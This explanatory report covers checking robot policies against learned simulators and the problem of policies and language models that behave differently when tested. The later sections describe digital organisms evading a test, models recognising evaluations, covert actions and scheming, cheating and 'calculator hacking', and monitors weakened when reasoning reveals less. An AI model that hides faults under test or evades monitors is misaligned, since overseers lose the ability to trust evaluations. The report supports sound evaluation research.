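A team that chose the policy with the highest simulated score would have chosen one that always fell. However, the scores aren't strictly comparable, because the released simulator makes five predictions at each step and lowers the score when they disagree, but the rebuilt versions had no such penalty. Singh had no physical robot, so all the falls occurred in his MuJoCo model.

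The physics test had its own scoring problem, because policies could rank high by standing still. In a later experiment, Singh trained policies in the released simulator and eight compressed copies of it, then scored them in MuJoCo with the reward used in training. Two of the most damaged copies produced policies that never fell because they stood still, and these copies ranked third and fourth of the nine simulators.

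Singh therefore added a walking score. Let v be the robot's horizontal velocity and w its turning rate, and let v* and w* be the values it was told to reach. Each time step before a fall earns

exp(−[|v − v*|² + (w − w*)²] / 0.25)

and each step after a fall earns nothing. Following the command perfectly earns 1 per step, and an error of half a metre per second earns 0.37. The trusted policy averaged 0.942, while standing still averaged only 0.069.

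### Accurate predictions and useless policies

Singh's results suggest that a team can't reliably check a learned simulator by how well it predicts recorded movements. He trained one simulator on 6 million steps from his MuJoCo model, and it predicted new MuJoCo recordings better than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But the trusted policy fell in 39 percent of episodes in this simulator and in none in the released one.

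He made 18 more versions of the released simulator by adapting it slightly to MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted movement 1 and 8 steps ahead better than the original, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk.

A likely explanation, mentioned earlier, is that training drives policies far from the recorded movements. Singh doesn't claim to have established the cause.

Running the trusted policy inside each simulator was a better check. Two measurements from this test were used to rank the released simulator and its 18 adapted versions, and the rankings correlated at 0.84 and 0.79 with how well new policies walked. But all 19 simulators had the same origin, so the test may only have measured how much each had changed from the original. A team building its first simulator may also not have a trusted policy.

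### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

When a team has tested several policies in both worlds, it can measure how well the simulated scores predict the real ones. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. For policies with simulated scores sᵢ and real scores rᵢ, it is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages. It ranges from −1 to 1.

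In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses of the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. It measures only how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it can be low even when the simulator ranks every policy correctly. And if the policies perform about equally well in reality, small random differences in their scores can change the correlation greatly.

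"Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation" proposes a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores. Otherwise it is zero. The measure takes the largest violation involving each policy and averages these over all policies. A value of 0 means a perfect ranking, and swapping two policies with nearly equal real scores adds little.

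Here are four invented policies:

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

The average simulated score is 0.70 and the average real score is 0.55. With these averages, the correlation is 0.12/√(0.14 × 0.13), or 0.89. The simulator ranks only B and C in the wrong order. Their real scores differ by 0.10, so the mean maximum rank violation is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/4, or 0.05.

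Both results look good even though every simulated score is too high. Neither measure would change if the simulator added another 0.10 to every score, so neither can detect an exploit that raises all policies' scores equally. A team that needs to know how often a robot will succeed therefore can't rely on these measures alone.

### Results for robot arms in 2026

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applies these measures to five vision-language-action policies. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks in three simulated benchmarks to the same tasks on a real robot arm. They varied the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instruction, and the objects. The table averages the results over these changes, but SIMPLER has no test with new objects.

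| Benchmark | Simulator | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Isaac Sim | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | MuJoCo | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | SAPIEN | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The averages don't show that a benchmark can predict one kind of robustness well and another poorly. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the wording changed, with a correlation of 0.987. When the appearance of the scene changed, its correlation was 0.241 and its mean maximum rank violation was 0.188.

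The table is weak evidence about the physics engines, because the benchmarks also differ in their images, objects and tests. Li and colleagues, who built SIMPLER, found strong correlations when they tested other policies and two other robots. The real-world rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had five real episodes per task under each kind of change, or 45 over nine tasks. At that sample size, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, enough to swap the ranks of policies with similar ability.

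In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement. Their system uses a video of a scene to build a simulated copy of it. Over seven tasks and five types of policy, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.911, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.018. They also report a correlation more than 0.59 higher than with PolaRiS, an earlier system. However, PolaRiS normally gives policies a little extra training on simulated data before testing them. The comparison omitted this step, so it doesn't show how well PolaRiS performs when used as intended.

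A simulator that predicts task success may still fail to predict how often a robot does something unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 episodes in each of twelve combinations of policy and condition. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The simulation still revealed some unsafe behaviour that also occurred on the real arm, such as one policy knocking an object over before opening a drawer.

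### When a policy trains against the simulator

A high correlation found for one set of policies may not hold for a policy that has trained in the simulator and learned to exploit it.

Suppose the team in the invented four-policy example trains a fifth policy, E, by trial and error in the same simulator. E learns to exploit a quirk in the simulator and scores 0.98 there, but only 0.20 in reality. Adding E lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.19 and raises the mean maximum rank violation from 0.05 to 0.40. The quirk was there all along, but the first four policies didn't use it, so their scores didn't reveal it.

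Training makes this more likely, as happened with the four-legged robot. Mouret and colleagues' simulator was accurate for many gaits, but evolution in simulation alone tended to favor gaits that it modeled inaccurately.

Many of the best recent correlations between simulated and real scores come from policies that had little opportunity to exploit the simulator's flaws. Li and colleagues studied policies trained on real data and used the simulator only to test them. Ranawaka and colleagues also tested policies without adapting them to the simulator. These results are good reasons to trust the simulators for comparing such policies, but they provide little evidence about a policy trained for millions of episodes to score well in the simulator.

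Even modest training in a simulator can affect the match. In the work on the three benchmarks, the researchers collected demonstrations in REALM and trained the policies to imitate them. A little of this training raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878, probably because it helped the policies cope with unfamiliar simulated images. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would hurt each policy than it was with no extra training. The researchers suggest the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks. Trial-and-error training could distort the match further, because it can directly reward exploits and imitation doesn't.

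A team that trains policies in a simulator should therefore include some of those policies in its real tests, and repeat the comparison after much longer training. Fixing a known quirk doesn't permanently restore confidence in the simulator. If Kadian and colleagues had trained new policies with sliding turned off, those policies could still have exploited another error.

### Correcting simulated scores with paired trials

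A small number of real trials can also correct the average of a large number of simulated ones. For each real trial, the team recreates the same conditions in the simulator and runs the same policy there. It then calculates

corrected estimate = simulated mean + mean of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a policy averages 0.85 over 1,000 simulated episodes. Across 40 separate pairs of real and simulated episodes, it averages 0.60 in reality and 0.82 in simulation. The mean difference is −0.22, so the corrected estimate of its real-world average is 0.85 − 0.22 = 0.63.

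The correction gives 0.63 rather than the observed 0.60 because the 40 paired conditions seem to have been slightly harder than usual. The policy scored 0.82 on them in simulation, compared with 0.85 over the larger sample. If conditions that are harder in simulation are also harder in reality, the policy would have done a little better in reality over the larger sample.

The estimate adds the average paired difference, real score minus simulated score, to the simulated mean. It is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, because the paired differences correct for the simulator's average error. This only works if the paired conditions are a random sample from the same environment distribution as the other simulated episodes. If the team picks conditions where it expects trouble, the correction will usually be too large.

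### How many real trials this saves

The uncertainty depends mainly on how consistent the paired differences are. Let n be the number of pairs and N the number of additional simulated episodes. The variance of the corrected estimate is

(variance of the paired differences)/n + (variance of the simulated scores)/N

With real trials alone, it would be the variance of the real scores divided by n.

Suppose real scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.40 and simulated scores 0.30. The table shows the standard error of the estimate for different correlations between the paired scores:

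| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 40 real trials alone | 0.063 |
| 40 pairs and 1,000 simulated episodes, correlation 0.6 | 0.052 |
| 40 pairs and 1,000 simulated episodes, correlation 0 | 0.080 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the method is about as precise as 58 real trials. With no correlation, it is less precise than ignoring the simulator, because each difference includes the random variation of both scores. In this example, the method helps only when the correlation is above about 0.39. This is the correlation between one policy's simulated and real scores in individual conditions, and it can be much lower than the correlation between the average scores of different policies.

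Running more simulated episodes soon stops lowering the standard error by much. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number would lower it only from 0.052 to 0.051. More pairs, or a simulator that matches individual trials better, would lower it much more.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction for robot arms. Its method, SureSim, also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for small samples and doesn't assume normally distributed scores. The preferred version of SureSim calculates the simulated mean from both the paired and the additional simulated scores.

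They tested two policies that pick up objects and put them in or on a container. Each comparison used 60 pairs, drawn repeatedly from results for about 120 real objects. These are the results at 90 percent confidence:

| Policy and conditions | Correlation within pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one object | 0.72 | more than 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | more than 20% |
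| π0, three easier starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulated evaluations reduced the average width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. That saves useful time when each real trial takes several minutes, but the team still has to run most of the real trials.

The last row leaves out one hard starting position. π0 mostly succeeded from the three easier ones, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained, so the benefit disappeared. A team should therefore measure the correlation between its own paired simulated and real results before running a large simulation.

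To pair simulated trials with real ones, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in both, because some policies make random choices. They also ran the policy in simulation from 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square around each real starting position and averaged the results. A tiny difference in position can turn a successful grasp into a failure, so a single simulated run would have been a noisy match for the real one.

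The guarantee assumes that all the conditions come from one distribution. In the experiments, the pairs used the researchers' own objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used more than 2,000 objects from an existing collection. The researchers removed objects that had no real counterpart in category or shape, but the two sets weren't random samples from the same source, so the intervals are reliable only to the extent that the sets are similar.

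In work presented in 2026, Weng and colleagues treat the same problem as a series of bets on what the next real trial will show. They prove that their estimate beats a plain average of real trials when the available simulators have some ability to predict the results. SureSim also requires this ability, because a simulator that can't predict real trials can't replace any of them.

### What the correction does to an exploit

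If a policy's high score depends on a simulator quirk, the paired trials will lower its estimate, even if the team doesn't know what the exploit is. The invented exploiter from earlier sections scores 0.95 in simulation but achieves 0.30. If the quirk doesn't exist in reality, the exploiter's paired trials will differ by about −0.65 on average, and the corrected estimate will be close to 0.30.

A large correction may come from too much friction or unrealistic lighting in the simulator, so it doesn't prove that the policy exploited anything. The team can start looking for the cause in the pairs that differ most.

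The correction also applies only to the average. Forty random pairs can easily miss an exploit's rare failures, which a deliberate search is better suited to finding.

The real trials must also be scored accurately. If a policy only appears to succeed on camera in both simulation and the real trials, like the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object but didn't, the simulated and real scores will agree, the correction will be close to zero, and the confidence interval may be narrow even though both scores are wrong.

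## Policies that behave differently when tested

The tests described so far can miss an exploit because every environment shares the same flaw. They can also miss one because the policy responds to the test itself, avoiding the exploit during testing and resuming it afterwards. The score may then accurately reflect how the policy behaves in the test but not how it will behave in deployment.

### Digital organisms that stopped replicating

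Lehman and colleagues describe an early case involving Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, so they replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how populations evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and faster replication would have confused the results. He therefore paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

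Replication rates stayed constant at first but then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave organisms the same inputs every time, while inputs in the main environment varied at random. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They passed the test, returned to the main population and replicated faster than their ancestors.

Selection and a detectable difference between the test environment and the normal one are enough to produce different behavior under test, without any understanding or intent. Mutation produces many variants, and a few happen to stop replicating when they receive the test inputs. The test deletes fast replicators that don't stop and spares those that do, which then leave more descendants. A team that trains policies and discards the ones that fail a test could produce the same result by accident.

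Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test by not performing it.

These organisms no longer had to detect the test, because it was short enough to pass by luck. Ten independent trials per mutant would have cut the chance of passing from 50 to 0.1 percent for a mutant that performed the task half the time. But a mutant that performed it only a tenth of the time would still have had a 35 percent chance of passing, and new mutants kept appearing.

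The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

### When a test is informative

A test can show how a policy will behave in deployment only if the policy can't use any feature that distinguishes the test from deployment. Differences that the policy can't observe don't make the test less reliable.

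A short calculation shows how strict this condition is. Let p be the share of deployment episodes in which a policy commits some fault, and t the share of test episodes. Suppose a person receives the record of one episode, which is equally likely to come from either. They guess "deployment" if the record contains the fault and "test" if it doesn't. The guess is right with probability

p/2 + (1 − t)/2 = 1/2 + (p − t)/2

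The best possible detector must do at least as well as this simple rule. If its accuracy is a, then

p − t ≤ 2a − 1

If the best detector can only guess at random whether an episode comes from the test or from deployment, its accuracy a is 0.5, and the fault can't be more common in deployment than in the test. But if a is even slightly above 0.5, the test can still miss most occurrences of a rare fault. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 percent of deployment episodes and 1 percent of test episodes. Given equal numbers of each, a rule that guesses "deployment" when the fault occurs and "test" otherwise is right only 54.5 percent of the time.

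### A fault that the test suppresses

Suppose a policy shows a fault in 10 percent of deployment episodes, but some feature of the test suppresses the fault in 90 percent of the cases where it would otherwise occur. The fault then appears in only 1 percent of test episodes.

Suppose a policy has a fault that appears in 10 percent of deployment episodes, but the policy suppresses it to 1 percent during testing. Without suppression, the chance of seeing no fault in 30 test episodes would be 4 percent (0.9³⁰). With suppression, the chance of seeing none is 13 percent even after 200 episodes (0.99²⁰⁰). A tester who sees no fault in 200 episodes would calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that the fault rate is below about 1.5 percent. That bound is correct for test conditions, but the deployment rate is nearly seven times higher.

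More varied test environments don't help if they all share the feature that distinguishes testing from ordinary use. A robot might behave differently in a laboratory because the floor is unusually clean. Even if the tester varied the furniture, lighting and task, the clean floor would still suppress the fault in every episode. Removing the distinguishing feature from even a few episodes is more useful. If 20 of the 200 episodes took place on an ordinary floor, the chance of missing the fault would fall from 13 to 2 percent.

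Evidence from language models suggests that very different tests can share features that identify them as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 public and private tests. Some measured skill in mathematics or programming, and others looked for deception or reward hacking. A second copy of the model read each episode and judged whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the episodes in every group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

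### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. The two need separate measurements, and Williams and colleagues made both. They measured the ability by asking the second copy to classify episodes. For stated belief, they used a monitor to search the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

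| Source of episodes | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model could recognize nearly every test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only a small share of the reward-hacking episodes. The rarity of such mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognize when it is being tested.

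Researchers can also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a network's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six openly available models on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt suggested a real user and the other suggested a test. For each model, they used the average difference to build a probe, a simple formula that scores how test-like the activity is on a new prompt. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random user prompt more than 70 percent of the time.

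The models rarely mentioned this distinction. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to a set of test prompts showed no sign of awareness. The probe was poor at predicting which responses did, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model. For four of the six models, a probe built from a random direction did at least as well. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the test side made some of them mention testing more often, but the experiment didn't measure whether they behaved better.

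### Rates in recent models

A model can become more aware of being tested during training that includes no alignment tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports this in o3, an earlier reasoning model. During part of its reinforcement learning, which was improving its general abilities, the share of alignment-test episodes in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers suspect that reasoning about grading helps models earn reward in many tasks, in which case training would select for it without anyone intending to.

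System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now often include rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade news site. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded that, because awareness was so common, the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

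Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses an internal measure as well as written reasoning. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each episode of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the share of episodes that reached this level:

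| Model | Episodes scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism, because a choice shaped by awareness might be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made, or simply different.

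A drop in how often a model says it is being tested can also be misleading, because the model may still recognize tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned testing less often than its predecessor, although other analyses suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports that the models were aware of being tested at significant rates and didn't always say so.

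### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can't establish that awareness of a test changes a model's behavior by comparing episodes in which the model mentions a test with episodes in which it doesn't. A scenario with an obvious trap may lead a model both to mention testing and to behave well, even if neither causes the other. To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers have to vary it and keep the rest of the episode the same.

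OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added them.

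In the same work, training models to reason about a set of rules against scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, across more than 180 test environments. But the models also became more aware that they were being evaluated, which could explain part of the drop. On a separate set of conversations meant to represent real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns against comparing the two reductions directly because they were measured differently.

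A simpler intervention is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias and made almost every model more likely to mention testing.

Signs of testing can affect closely related models differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line about a benchmark to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. The experiment can also underestimate the effect of awareness, because a model that already suspects a test may change little when the line is added.

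Some signs of a test affect only the style of a model's answers. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), exam-like wording led the open model GPT-OSS-20B to write longer reasoning on mathematics problems but did not consistently improve its accuracy.

Awareness of being tested can even make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models mentioned evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test episodes and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

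The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed they were being tested. When they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as an attack. The researchers didn't assign these guesses at random, and the test and real situations matched only approximately, so the comparison doesn't prove that the guesses caused the difference. Still, it makes it risky to assume that models always behave worse in real situations than in tests.

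### Matching test inputs to deployment

Ofria's first fix applies to other policies. If a robot's tests use perfect camera images and its deployment doesn't, the tester can add the noise and delays recorded in deployment to the tests. The main drawback is the work of finding and removing each sign that distinguishes a test from deployment. This work may need repeating because, according to Infobae, OpenAI found that newer models may detect that a test is artificial even when the previous generation didn't.

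One way to check how closely a simulated test matches real use is to have a detector try to tell them apart. Williams and colleagues did this for simulated coding sessions, in which another language model supplies the results that real software tools would return. They gave a detector a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and it had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the detector picked the simulated version only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the detector picked the simulated version 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the 50 percent expected from guessing.

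The detector was right 50.5 percent of the time. The limit derived earlier also holds for choices between pairs, so even if no detector could do better, a fault could still be one percentage point more common in deployment than in the test, or 1,000 extra cases in 100,000 episodes. Another detector, possibly the policy under test itself, might do better. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports a similar warning from Anthropic that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

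### Drawing tests from recorded deployment

A team can test a model on records of real deployment instead of imitating deployment. Williams and colleagues used conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying information removed. They picked a user's message at random, deleted everything after it and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the rate of each kind as a forecast of its rate in deployment, which they could check after release.

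This removed most of the signs of a test. GPT-5.2's detector classified 5.12 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.38 percent for real ones. But in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations with users. A new model that continues an older model's conversations might detect the change in style.

Over several releases in the GPT-5 series, kinds of misbehaviour covered by the company's usual set of difficult prompts became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model.

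The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real technical set-ups. If the two set-ups had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

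Recorded data also has limits that are harder to fix. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Old conversations may not test a new model's new abilities, and usually only the developer has access to the private records. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI found that the public data did worst where use had changed most since it was collected, especially in technical work and tasks where models act on their own.

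A robot's recorded sensor data stops being valid once the new policy moves the robot differently from the old one, because the recording doesn't contain what the robot would have seen next. Testers then need a simulator to generate the missing data, and the simulator may introduce new cues that reveal the test.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring measures behaviour in deployment, as Ofria's final fix did, so no test has to match real conditions. Its main drawback is that it detects faults only after they have happened. If a monitor recognizes half of a policy's faults, an average of two will occur by the time it catches the first. That may be acceptable for a robot that drops cups, but not for one that could injure someone. Releasing the policy to a few users first limits the damage, but rare faults then take longer to appear.

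Monitoring also takes computing power and human attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company monitors all external use in which the model can operate software tools, and that this uses significant computing power. Within the company, its monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

A monitor that uses the same flawed score as the test will miss the same exploits in deployment. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning becomes less useful when that reasoning reveals less. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A team therefore also needs to check what the policy did and what resulted, for example by counting the cups that reached the sink unbroken.
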